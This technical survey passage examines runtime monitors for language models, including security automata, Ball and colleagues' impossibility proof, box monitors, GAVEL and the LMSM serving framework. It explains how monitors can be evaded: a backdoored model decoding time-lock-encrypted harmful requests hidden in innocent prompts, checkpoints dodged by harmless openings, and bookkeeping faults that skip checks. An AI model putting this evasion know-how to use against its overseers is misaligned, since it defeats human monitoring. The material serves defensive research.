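| Release nothing after a score of 0.7 or more | Release | Yes |
| The user has the full answer within three seconds | Clock tick | No |
| Release no part of an answer that ever scores 0.7 or more, with streaming | Score | No |
| The same rule, with the whole answer held until the end | Release | Yes |

The first rule, which the probe automaton enforced earlier, works like the login rule in that the monitor cannot prevent the score but can block everything that follows.

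The last two rows contain the same rule. With streaming, the user already has the earlier tokens when a later one scores 0.84 and the answer breaks the rule. The monitor could have withheld those tokens, but there was no reason to at the time, and withholding them in every answer would have interfered with harmless ones. If the service holds the whole answer until every token is scored, the monitor can still prevent the violation.

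A service can also compromise by releasing text with a fixed delay. With a delay of 50 tokens, the monitor can withhold a dangerous passage if a high score arrives within the next 50 tokens, but it cannot take back older text, which has already been released. Frost mentions a system called SentGuard that holds each sentence until a classifier has checked it, so the delay varies with sentence length.

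### What the monitor can compute

A monitor can fail because it doesn't see the events it needs, or because it sees them but can't work out whether the run breaks the rule. Hamlen and colleagues separate these failures because they need different remedies. A more powerful monitor might fix the second, but it cannot fix the first if it sees only the same events. For an activation monitor, the first might call for reading another layer, and the second for a better classifier.

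Viswanathan's requirement that an algorithm be able to check each finite run rules out the most extreme computing failures. Even with this requirement, Hamlen and colleagues found that Schneider's class still included rules that no monitor can enforce. They compared monitors with program rewriting, in which a tool changes a program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule. Monitoring is a special case of rewriting, because a tool can insert the monitor's checks into the program. Rewriting should therefore be able to enforce any rule that a monitor can, but it could not enforce some rules in the class. The rules that monitors can enforce are those that are both in the class and enforceable by rewriting.

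Rewriting can also enforce rules outside Schneider's class, such as the earlier rule about hiding a secret file, and even some rules that no algorithm can check in advance. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to change its weights before deployment. But a rewriter must preserve the behaviour of programs that already comply, and nobody has a general way to prove that retraining a network does this.

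### Filters weaker than the model

Theorems about computability allow a monitor any finite amount of time, but a real filter has to use much less computation than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap in computation can defeat a filter that reads only the prompt. Given any language model, they construct another that behaves almost identically on ordinary prompts but also answers harmful requests hidden inside innocent-looking ones. No filter that runs much faster than the new model can reliably tell the disguised prompts from ordinary ones.

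Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its creator can solve quickly but everyone else can solve only through a long series of steps. The creator multiplies two primes to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r* to the power 2^*t* is divided by *n*. For example, the primes could be 7 and 11, which makes *n* 77, with *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver who does not know the primes starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Because the creator knows the primes, she can use a standard theorem to replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so she computes 2^4 and also gets 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long and *t* is large, the squaring takes very long but the shortcut is still fast.

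The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. A program that generates ordinary prompts normally uses random bits to choose each word. For instance, two bits can decide whether to use a word with a one-in-four chance. The attacker supplies the disguised string in place of these bits, and the program writes an ordinary-looking prompt.
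3. The specially constructed model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request.
4. If it finds a harmful request, it answers that request. Otherwise, it answers the visible prompt as the original model would.

The filter can also recover the bits, but it does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look random. The filter could reject every prompt, but that would make the model useless.

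The result assumes that ordinary prompts are varied enough to hide the string. It also assumes that the repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who does not know the primes, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that any deployed model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain.

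Ball and colleagues do not need the puzzle if the model and the attacker share a secret key. Disguised prompts then get past any polynomial-time filter, even one with more computing power than the model. This setup describes a model with a deliberate backdoor rather than one that someone has merely failed to align.

They also proved that, in some settings, no efficient filter that reads the model's answers can tell harmful ones from harmless ones, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. To prove this, they define harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle that would take exponentially long. The result therefore matters in practice only if some real harms are similarly hard to recognise from the text. As a possible example, they suggest a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

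Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in real models. They gave several filters increasing numbers of queries and found that the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit, because their tests used keywords to decide which answers were harmful and the filters relied on simple heuristics. Their "white-box-inspired" filter also uses the answer's length and a measure of confidence, but it does not read activations.

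### What this leaves open for activation monitors

The filters in Ball and colleagues' main theorem cannot access the model's weights or internal computation when they check a prompt. An activation monitor can read the internal computation, which could remove the computing disadvantage. The constructed model has to solve the puzzle and decrypt the harmful request before it can answer, so a monitor that could read the decrypted request from the model's internal state would not need to solve the puzzle itself. A transformer has a fixed number of layers per token, so a long series of squarings would probably have to run over many tokens, and the monitor could read activations at each of them.

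But the theorem does not show that such a monitor would succeed. The model might represent the decrypted request in a form that was absent from the probe's training data, and a developer building a backdoor could deliberately choose such a form.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues on practical grounds for reading a model's internal states, because guards outside the model cannot observe how an injected instruction redirects its attention. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a detector, SIREN, which uses linear probes to find safety-related neurons in many layers and combines them with weights that differ by layer. SIREN substantially outperformed leading open-source guard models on several benchmarks, with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. A small classifier can evidently make good use of computation that the larger model has already done.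 However, these benchmarks use fixed examples, so they do not test SIREN against an attacker like the one Ball and colleagues describe, who designs each prompt to escape the filter.

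## Turning activations into events: box monitors and GAVEL

A security automaton reads discrete events such as FileRead and Send, but an activation is a list of numbers with no built-in meaning, so something has to turn it into an event first. The probe automaton did this by comparing a score with 0.7. From 2018 onwards, researchers working on image classifiers compared each new activation with a record of past ones. GAVEL, a system from 2026, instead detects named behaviours in a language model and combines them in logical rules.

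### Neuron patterns in image classifiers

An image classifier has to pick one of the classes it was trained on, even if the picture shows something else. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of a driving system that labels a scooter as a car. The paper's monitor warns when nothing similar in the training data supports a decision.

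They monitor layers that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron is either on or off, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a pattern of 40 bits. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store every pattern that a correctly classified image produced, along with all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of those, which is the number of bits in which two patterns differ. If 001 is stored, a distance of 1 also admits 101, 011 and 000. They call this set the "comfort zone" of the class. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor warns if the image's pattern is outside that class's zone.

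In one test, the network read handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST and got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. Cheng and colleagues give the share of images the monitor flagged and the share of those that were errors. The last two columns follow from these figures:

| Hamming distance | Images flagged | Errors caught | Correct decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 69% | 6.9% |
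| 1 | 2.01% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 16% | 0.4% |

At a distance of 2, the monitor almost never interrupts a correct decision, but it also misses 84% of the errors.

On/off patterns become hard to store for large layers. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit of their data structure at around 200 neurons, while an activation in a large language model has thousands of entries. The patterns also discard how strongly each neuron responds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that using several bits per neuron instead leaves the Hamming distance without a physical interpretation.

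### Boxes of past values

The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses the neurons' actual values. For each class, it records the lowest and highest value of every neuron over the correctly classified training images. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts a decision only if every neuron's value is within its limits. Checking 10,000 digits took 2 seconds with boxes on four layers, compared with 17 seconds with on/off patterns on one layer.

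Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two neurons. Four training inputs that the network correctly assigned to class 1 produced these values:

| Training input | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| B | 0.222 | 0.162 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The box around them runs from 0.078 to 0.79 for the first neuron and from 0.062 to 0.71 for the second. But the network also misclassified two class 2 inputs as class 1, and these inputs produced (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). Both points are inside the box, so the monitor would accept these decisions even though its builders already know they are wrong.

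Wu and colleagues therefore build boxes from the wrong decisions too. If a new vector is in both kinds of box, the monitor returns "uncertain". They also divide the vectors into clusters and draw a smaller box around each, as Henzinger and colleagues had done. In the example, the four correct vectors form two clusters:

| Values of the two neurons | One box of correct decisions | The same box, plus a box of errors | Two smaller boxes, plus a box of errors |
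|---|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13), a new input | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| (0.58, 0.56), a new input | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| (0.289, 0.281), a known error | Accept | Uncertain | Reject |

Smaller boxes catch more abnormal inputs, but in the extreme case each box contains a single training vector and the monitor rejects almost everything new. Large boxes let more abnormal inputs through. When Wu and colleagues tested a network trained on digits with pictures of clothing, most of their monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures until the researchers shrank the boxes.

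### What acceptance shows

Henzinger and colleagues call a box converged if no further input from the known classes would enlarge it. If a converged box rejects a decision, the input does not belong to the predicted class. If it accepts the decision, the input may still belong to another class, because the box also contains points that no training input produced. In practice, nobody can be sure that a box has converged without trying every possible input from the known classes.

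These monitors enforce the rule "act on a decision only if its activation resembles those of correct decisions in training". Cheng and colleagues describe the comfort zone as a safety property, but a monitor can apply this rule without error and still accept an incorrect decision. In the digit test, most of the network's errors produced patterns close to those of correct decisions, so accepting them was consistent with the rule.

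Wu and colleagues point out that, unlike ordinary runtime monitors, these monitors are not derived from a formal specification and do not consider the order of actions. Each image is effectively a run with one event, so the automaton needs no memory.

Checking whether activations resemble past ones also works poorly for many uses of a language model, because an unusual question may be harmless and a scam may use ordinary language. An operator who wants to stop scams needs events that correspond to what the model is doing, such as asking for money or making a threat.

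### GAVEL's cognitive elements

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., ICLR 2026) defines 23 such events, called cognitive elements. Seven are directives to the user, such as Click/Enter and Send/Transfer. Three are tasks, including Create Content, and six are behaviours, including Threaten and Masquerade as Human. The other seven are topics, such as Taxation and Personal Information.

Operators combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The approach comes from cybersecurity, where organisations share detection rules for tools such as Snort. GAVEL's rule for phishing, in which a scammer tricks people into clicking a link or giving away information, is:

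Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

Building the detector takes four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short texts for each element, such as threatening sentences for Threaten.
2. The researchers give each text to the model they want to monitor and tell it to think about the element while revising the text.
3. As the model writes its revision, they record the output of the attention step at a series of middle and later layers, and join these outputs into one long vector per token.
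4. A small recurrent network, which processes five tokens at a time, learns to estimate the probability of each element from these vectors.

The detector caught 95.5% of cases on average when it used attention outputs, compared with 82.3% when it used the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons.

During a conversation, GAVEL counts an element as present once its probability passes a threshold, and keeps counting it for a window of tokens, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. When the elements present satisfy a rule, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its answer with a fixed reply or steer its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection.

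Because elements are separate from rules, an operator can write a new rule from existing elements without retraining the detector. The example texts don't depend on any particular model, so other operators can use them to train detectors for their own models.

### GAVEL's results

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote rules for nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and three types of scam. GPT-4.1 generated the test conversations, each with 7 to 18 exchanges, and GPT-5 checked them. Each category had 150 conversations with misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. For racist content, the harmless set included questions about the culture and history of ethnic groups. The researchers set aside 50 of the misuse conversations in each category for choosing thresholds.

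The main comparison used Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: misuse caught and harmless conversations left alone. The table gives averages over the nine categories for GAVEL and some of the alternatives:

| Method | What it uses | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Elements and rules | 96% | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | The text | 93% | 3% |
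| Activation classifier | Activations, with one class per kind of misuse | 92% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | The text | 69% | Under 1% |
| CAST | One direction in activation space | 59% | 60% |

The activation classifier is the most informative comparison because it reads the same kind of activations as GAVEL but learns each kind of misuse as a whole. It wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. GAVEL also worked on three other models and, in four categories, on conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training texts were in English. It increased Mistral-7B's time per token by less than 1%.

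The results were weaker on ordinary conversations. GAVEL wrongly flagged 0.8% of conversations in the DialogueSum dataset but 8.8% of those in UltraChat, where the activation classifier flagged only 3%. If one conversation in a thousand were misuse, about 88 of every 89 alarms would be false at the 8.8% rate. False-alarm rates within a category also vary between experiments. For online shopping scams, Rozenfeld and colleagues report 0%, 4% and 14% in different tables.

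They also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which read the text and had a description of each kind of misuse. The two did about equally well on undisguised misuse. When the researchers surrounded harmful text with much more harmless text, GPT-4 caught none of the tax scams, while GAVEL caught 86%. But when they told the model writing the scam to avoid detection, GAVEL's detection rate for tax scams fell to 71%, while GPT-4 caught 91%. None of these attacks was designed to keep particular elements from appearing in the activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult and leave it to future work.

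### When an element deserves its name

The probe automaton's rule contained only scores and releases. GAVEL's rules contain words such as Threaten, which makes them readable but easy to misinterpret, because the event GAVEL detects is that the recurrent network's output for Threaten passed its threshold.

The training method has the model revise threatening sentences under an instruction to think about threats, so the detector may learn to recognise text about threats as well as the act of threatening someone. It should detect the element when the model threatens a user in an unfamiliar style, but not when the model translates a threat or advises someone who has received one.

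High accuracy on whole rules does not settle this. The phishing rule would often give the same verdict even if a detector confused Click/Enter with Provide/Give, because either element satisfies the bracketed part. A better test would vary the element while keeping the topic and wording as similar as possible.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, on detectors meant to determine whether a described case breaks a written rule. They tested a simple activation probe of their own and several guard models, which are separate models that check text. Their probe scored 0.952 on the main benchmark, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, it scored 0.955. The probe had evidently learned to recognise descriptions that sound like violations, whatever the rule was.

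They then built a benchmark on which this shortcut fails. Each item crosses two rules with two cases, as in this example:

| | Company keeps data for 400 days | Company deletes data after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each answer, so a detector has to combine them to do better than chance. Guessing would get all four combinations right 6.25% of the time. The original probe scored at most 3.5% on any model tested, and the best probe trained on the new benchmark scored 11%. One guard model designed to follow custom rules scored 1%. A language model that reasoned step by step got 74% right on a sample of 40 items, which shows the task is solvable.

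GAVEL may do better, because people write its rules and ordinary logic applies them, so the detector only has to recognise each element. The same kind of shortcut could still affect that step. A crossed test for Threaten could include both threats and harmless statements on each of several topics, so that neither topic nor vocabulary would be enough to identify a threat.

Another check is to compare a detector with simple baselines. Sadhu and colleagues found that a direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews scored 0.914 on their main benchmark, close to the probe's 0.952. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares monitors that use the visible text, the activations or both, to test whether activations improve predictions. If they don't, an operator could detect the element from the text alone. Features from sparse autoencoders need similar tests before they can serve as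 evidence, and any detector may need retesting after the model changes.

### How detector errors combine

Even if every element is accurately named, its detector will make some mistakes, and the rule determines how those mistakes affect the final result. Suppose each element's detector catches 95% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of conversations without the element, and that these errors are independent.

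Combining elements with AND makes a rule miss more conversations but reduces false alarms. The tax scam rule, Threaten AND Taxation, catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of conversations that contain both elements. It fires on only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of conversations that contain neither.

This protection is much weaker when one element is present. If a user discusses taxes and nobody makes a threat, the rule fires in 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 5%, of cases. The phishing rule is more prone to false alarms because an error in any of three detectors satisfies its OR. Suppose a user asks for a harmless article, so that Create Content is present and the other three elements are absent. At least one of the three detectors raises a false alarm in 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of cases, and the whole rule fires in about 13.5%.

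Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one network detects all 23 elements from the same activations. An unusual passage could trigger several elements at once, making the rule fire more often than this calculation suggests.

Long conversations also give the detector more chances to make a mistake. One detection makes an element present for the whole window, so with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per five-token segment, GAVEL would wrongly mark the element as present in 33% of conversations with 400 segments, again assuming independence. Keeping detections for the whole window helps against misdirection, because later harmless text cannot remove an element that GAVEL has already detected, but it also keeps every false detection.

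A rule can flag text it shouldn't even if the detectors for its elements are perfect. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda is Create Content AND Electoral Politics. A neutral article explaining how voters register would contain both elements, so the rule would flag it.

### Rules that ignore order

With a window that covers the whole conversation, GAVEL's state is the set of elements detected so far. For the tax scam rule, an automaton needs four states: neither element, only Threaten, only Taxation, and both. Once it reaches the last state, it stays there. The order of the elements and the distance between them make no difference. The rule can therefore fire if a user asks about a tax form and much later asks for a threatening line for a villain in a novel.

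Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file allows "Send, then FileRead" but not "FileRead, then Send". Both sequences contain the same set of events, so a rule in GAVEL's style could not distinguish them. In a romance scam, the scammer typically builds trust before asking for money. An automaton could require that order, but GAVEL's romance rule also fires if the request comes first.

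Rules that use NOT could take account of order to a limited extent. Suppose an operator added an element called Identity Check and wrote the rule Send/Transfer AND NOT Identity Check. The rule would fire if the model asked for a transfer before checking the user's identity, but not if the check came first. None of the nine published rules uses NOT. Using it would also change the effect of errors, because a false detection of Identity Check would keep the rule from firing.

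An operator could send GAVEL's elements to an automaton that does track order, but the detector would then have to get the timing right as well. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies monitors that receive an imperfect record of events, in which an event may be lost, replaced by another, repeated, or swapped with its neighbour.

GAVEL's published rules tolerate repeated and swapped events when the window covers the whole conversation, because neither changes which elements appear in it. A lost event matters only if its element appears nowhere else, but replacing one event with another can add an element that was never there. An automaton for romance scams would be more fragile because it depends on the order of events. If the detector needed several segments to recognise that the model was building trust, and the model asked for money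 in the meantime, the automaton would receive the two events in the wrong order and let the scam continue.

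## Language Model Security Modules: checking every request

An accurately named event is useless if the serving system loses it or attaches it to the wrong conversation. A busy server processes requests from dozens of people in one forward pass, and some of the shortcuts it takes to save time can skip a monitor's check without raising an error. Zhang and colleagues built Language Model Security Modules (LMSM) to prevent these failures. Its design comes from a framework in the Linux kernel, and it applies the reference monitor concept to activations more directly than GAVEL or the box monitors do.

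### Linux Security Modules

By the early 2000s several groups had written stronger access controls for Linux, but they disagreed on which rules the kernel should have. When the US National Security Agency presented its version, SELinux, to the kernel's developers, Linus Torvalds favoured a general framework that would let each group load its rules as a module. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework.

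The framework adds hooks to the kernel. Each hook calls the loaded module just before the kernel accesses an internal object such as a file. When a program tries to create a directory, for instance, the kernel runs its usual checks and then calls the module with the details of the new directory. If the module returns an error, the kernel does not create the directory. Checking requests as they enter the kernel would have been easier but less reliable, because at that point a request may contain only a file name, and the file behind the name can change between the check and the access.

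Most hooks are restrictive, meaning that a module can deny access the kernel was about to grant, but the kernel does not call the module if it has already denied access. The kernel also attaches a security field to each process, file and network packet, where a module can store data about that object.

The framework itself adds little overhead. Wright and colleagues found that it increased the time needed to compile the Linux kernel by at most 0.3%. Enforcing actual rules can slow a system much more. For example, a web server with SELinux loaded handled about 16 to 21% fewer connections per second.

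### Backends, policies and a shared path

LMSM divides the work in a similar way. A backend turns activations into evidence, a set of named numbers for each request. Each number can be a probe's margin (how far the activation lies from the probe's decision boundary, and on which side) or the value of an SAE feature. The evidence for a request must depend only on that request's activations and stay matched to that request. Within those limits, the backend's designers can compute it however they like.

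A policy is a file in which the operator specifies which evidence to use, when to evaluate it and which rules to apply. Rules can only refuse a request or end its answer, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter, as with Schneider's monitors.

A shared path handles everything else in the same way for every backend. It keeps each request's evidence with that request, runs every check the policy lists, and releases output only as those checks allow.

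Zhang and colleagues tested three backends on two small open models. One backend uses a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to imitate one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP).

| Backend | Model | Where it reads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Qwen3-4B | Input to the layer 24 MLP | 15 margins, one per kind of harm or other target |
| Transcoder | Qwen3-4B | The same place | 15 of 163,840 features |
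| SAE | Gemma-3-4B | Residual stream after layer 22 | 15 of 262,144 features |

LMSM uses probes fitted for the project, along with a transcoder and an SAE that other researchers had already released, neither for safety purposes. It computes only the 15 features used in its rules, so a larger transcoder would not slow the monitor.

### One request from prompt to release

Suppose Dana asks how to break into a company's network while 31 other people are using the same server. The operator's policy runs the probes and evaluates its rules once, at token 64.

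1. The server admits Dana's request, and LMSM creates an empty record under the request's identifier.
2. The server combines the 32 requests into a batch with one row for each. Dana's request is in row 5.
3. The GPU runs a forward pass on the whole batch. At layer 24, an added operation copies all the activations into a reserved area of GPU memory.
4. Before the model scores the candidates for the next token, LMSM updates Dana's record with the activation from row 5.
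5. Other people's answers end, and new requests take their place in the batch. Dana's request may move to row 2, but LMSM still finds her record by its identifier.
6. At token 64, the rules use evidence from the prompt, from tokens 1 to 32 and from tokens 33 to 64. One probe's evidence passes its threshold, so LMSM forces the model to end its answer.
7. The release gate, which has held back the whole answer until now, discards it and sends a fixed refusal.

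To keep the GPU busy, serving engines use continuous batching, removing finished requests and admitting new ones at each step instead of waiting for the whole batch to end. A request can therefore change rows while it is running, so a monitor that stored its evidence by row would be reading another request's conversation after step 5.

For each refusal, LMSM also saves the rule, the score, the threshold, the step and the policy version. An operator who gets complaints can then find out which rule caused them.

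### How a server can skip a check

The simplest way to read activations is to attach a short Python function to a layer so that it runs whenever the layer does. This works in a research script but can fail in a production engine such as vLLM. By default, vLLM records GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replays the recording.

Replay is fast because it skips the Python and other software layers that normally launch each operation, according to PyTorch's documentation. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, a guide to problems with these recordings, adds that a replay also skips any Python conditions and any changes the program would have made to stored values. A monitor written in Python would therefore not run during replay. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, the engine picks a recording to suit each batch and runs without one if none fits, so such a monitor might work on some batches and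 not on others.

Two other shortcuts change which activations the monitor can read:

- Prefix caching reuses earlier results when a new prompt begins with the same text as a previous one. The model does not process that text again, so no new activations appear for it.
- Chunked prefill splits a long prompt across several forward passes, so the monitor does not receive all of the prompt's activations at once.

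LMSM avoids both problems by reading the prompt's activations only at the last token, which vLLM always computes. To work with CUDA graphs, it includes the copying of activations among the recorded GPU operations, so every replay repeats it.

If the copy failed to run, the reserved memory would still contain the activations from the previous forward pass, and the monitor might score them as if they were new. LMSM therefore writes the current step number next to the activations. If the number is 40 when it should be 41, the monitor detects that the copy is missing. vLLM also caches compiled models, as its *torch.compile integration* describes, so it might load an old version that lacks the copying operation. LMSM prevents this by adding its own settings to the key that vLLM uses to look up cached versions.

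Before it accepts any requests, LMSM also checks that the engine can deliver all the evidence the policy needs, and it does not start if the engine cannot. During each request, it records whether every activation arrived and every evaluation ran. When the answer ends, the request gets one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failed | An activation is missing, or an evaluation that was due did not run | The fixed refusal |
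| Not reached | The answer ended before the evaluation point | The answer or a refusal, as the operator decided in advance |
| Completed | Every activation arrived and every evaluation ran | Whatever the rules decided |

Without a record that the monitor ran, a monitor that never ran looks the same as one that found nothing wrong, and the server would release the answer in both cases.

### One check or a check at every token

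Zhang and colleagues compare two schedules for the probes. The checkpoint policy evaluates its rules once, at token 64. The anytime policy keeps a running summary of the answer so far, evaluates it after every token, and acts the first time a score passes its threshold. Its interventions came after a median of 14 tokens.

The checkpoint policy uses less compute, but it doesn't evaluate anything after token 64. In the main tests, the models could write up to 16,384 tokens, including a reasoning trace before the answer, so the check often came before the model had written anything a user would want. The policy is in effect a prediction about the rest of the text. An attacker could try to evade the check by getting the model to start with harmless text. Answers of fewer than 64 tokens are never checked.

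The anytime policy covers every token the model processes, but each evaluation adds a chance of a false alarm. To act early, the policy must also rely on very little text.

Both policies held the whole answer until the end, so neither let the user see part of an answer that it later refused. With streaming, the gate would have to hold the first 64 tokens under the checkpoint policy and could then send the rest as the model wrote it. Under the anytime policy, the gate could send each token after evaluating it.

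### Tests of the shared path

Zhang and colleagues tested whether LMSM keeps evidence with the right request by sending each of 852 prompts twice while continuous batching moved the requests around. They repeated this with different backends, schedules and server settings. In 37,488 requests, no evidence or decision reached the wrong request.

They also tested the system with deliberate faults. They tried to start LMSM in 11 server configurations that it does not support, and the startup check stopped it each time. They then bypassed that check and removed the copying of activations for 384 requests. All 384 users would have received the fixed refusal, as would the users behind 32 further requests that each lost a single activation.

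One test kept the same probes and rules but stored evidence by row instead of by request, and did not clear it when a new request arrived. With the anytime policy, this changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the server released 878 responses that the complete system had refused.

Suppose, for example, that the running summary is an average, and the previous conversation in a row left 450 tokens with an average margin of −2, where positive values indicate harm. A new request in the same row then produces 14 tokens with a margin of +3. The average across both conversations is about −1.8, so the monitor lets the answer through even though the new tokens alone have a positive average.

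These 878 responses broke the policy, but some were probably harmless. Without any policy, Qwen3-4B gives harmful answers to only 39.4% of HarmBench prompts, and the probes also block requests that the model would have declined. Still, the test shows that a bookkeeping error can make a working detector ineffective.

The same change did much less damage to the checkpoint policy, because LMSM refused requests whose records showed missing activations or evaluations. The anytime policy had no check that could detect the mix-up. A record of which checks ran can therefore reveal a gap, but it may not reveal that the evidence belongs to someone else.

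Even with the complete system, two copies of the same prompt received different decisions in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs under the probe policies and the engine's default settings. Small rounding differences in a forward pass, which depend on the other requests in the batch, can move a score across its threshold. When Zhang and colleagues used a mode that removes this dependence, all 5,964 pairs matched. The mode works for Qwen3-4B but not for Gemma-3-4B.

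### Tests of the policies

The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts and the false-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. All of the figures are for Qwen3-4B with probes:

| Test | No policy | Checkpoint | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| StrongREJECT, attack success | 6.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
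| WildJailbreak, attack success | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| XSTest, false refusals | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

On XSTest, the checkpoint policy raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 2 to about 8. It did better than the anytime policy on every test except WildJailbreak, even though it checks only once, at token 64, rather than constantly. These tests used fixed prompts, and the result might change with attackers who know where the checkpoint is.

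The probes were trained on WildJailbreak's training data, so the HarmBench result is better evidence that they work on unfamiliar prompts. On 224 HarmBench prompts about behaviours not used in development, the checkpoint policy cut attack success from 36.2% to 2.2%. It also intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests. Almost all of the requests it intervened on were open-ended, and none were from the maths or programming tasks. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would interrupt about 22,000 of them.

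The attack success rates in the table depend on the judge, which was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Under the checkpoint policy, the rate of harmful releases on HarmBench was 3.3% with Llama Guard 3, 1.7% with WildGuard, and 8.4% with HarmBench's official classifier. The official classifier's rate without the policy was also higher, at 50.1%.

An operator could instead use Llama Guard 3 itself to filter finished answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches, with WildGuard as the judge:

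| Defence | Harmful releases, HarmBench | Harmful releases, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 filter | 3.3% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Checkpoint policy | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The probes let through about half as much harmful text as the filter but refused more harmless prompts. Using both worked best, which suggests that each catches some harmful text that the other misses.

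Training can also make a model refuse more often. ThinkSafe, the strongest training method Zhang and colleagues list, scored 9.6% on HarmBench and 0.3% on StrongREJECT, with 2.8% false refusals. It did worse than the probes on HarmBench and better on StrongREJECT, but these figures come from ThinkSafe's developers, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the tests.

### What the transcoder and SAE rules detect

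The transcoder and the SAE each had four rules for kinds of harm and two for copyright. The transcoder's cybercrime rule performed best. On its own, it reduced attack success on cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%, with 2.7% false refusals. The SAE's rule for chemical and biological harm reduced attack success in its category only from 46.3% to 25.9%.

Some of these rules often triggered on prompts outside the categories they are named for. The SAE's cybercrime rule triggered on 90% of cybercrime prompts, but also on 47% of prompts about other illegal activity and 9% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Its rule for illegal activity triggered more often on chemical and biological prompts (37%) than on prompts about illegal activity (33%).

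The copyright rules detect requests for copyrighted text, not copying itself. Each rule triggered on 92 to 96% of requests for its own kind of text, either books or song lyrics, and on at most 2% of requests for the other kind. But the two models reproduced the requested text in only 1.4% and 4.1% of their answers. The rules are still useful to an operator who wants to refuse such requests.

An operator can test these rules without deploying them. Each rule depends only on the highest value that each of its features reaches, and the gate releases nothing until the end, so the operator can use one run without enforcement to work out what any combination of rules would have done. Ray's warning about judging a gate from old records applies to agents, which may try something else when a gate blocks them. Here a refusal ends the answer, so there is no later behaviour to predict. The predictions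 were correct for all 2,556 requests that Zhang and colleagues checked for each of the two policies.

### What the checks cost

Every backend kept at least 96.4% of the engine's normal throughput. The relative slowdown is smaller for larger models, because the monitor does about the same amount of work while the forward pass takes longer. On models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, throughput under a checkpoint policy was 98.6 to 99.4% of normal.

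Less careful designs are much slower. Attaching a Python function requires the operator to turn off CUDA graphs, and the same checkpoint policy then kept only 35 to 49% of throughput. Sending the activations to the CPU to compute the transcoder's features kept 22% of throughput with 128 simultaneous requests. Many operators would probably turn off a monitor that slowed their system this much.

### Inlined reference monitors

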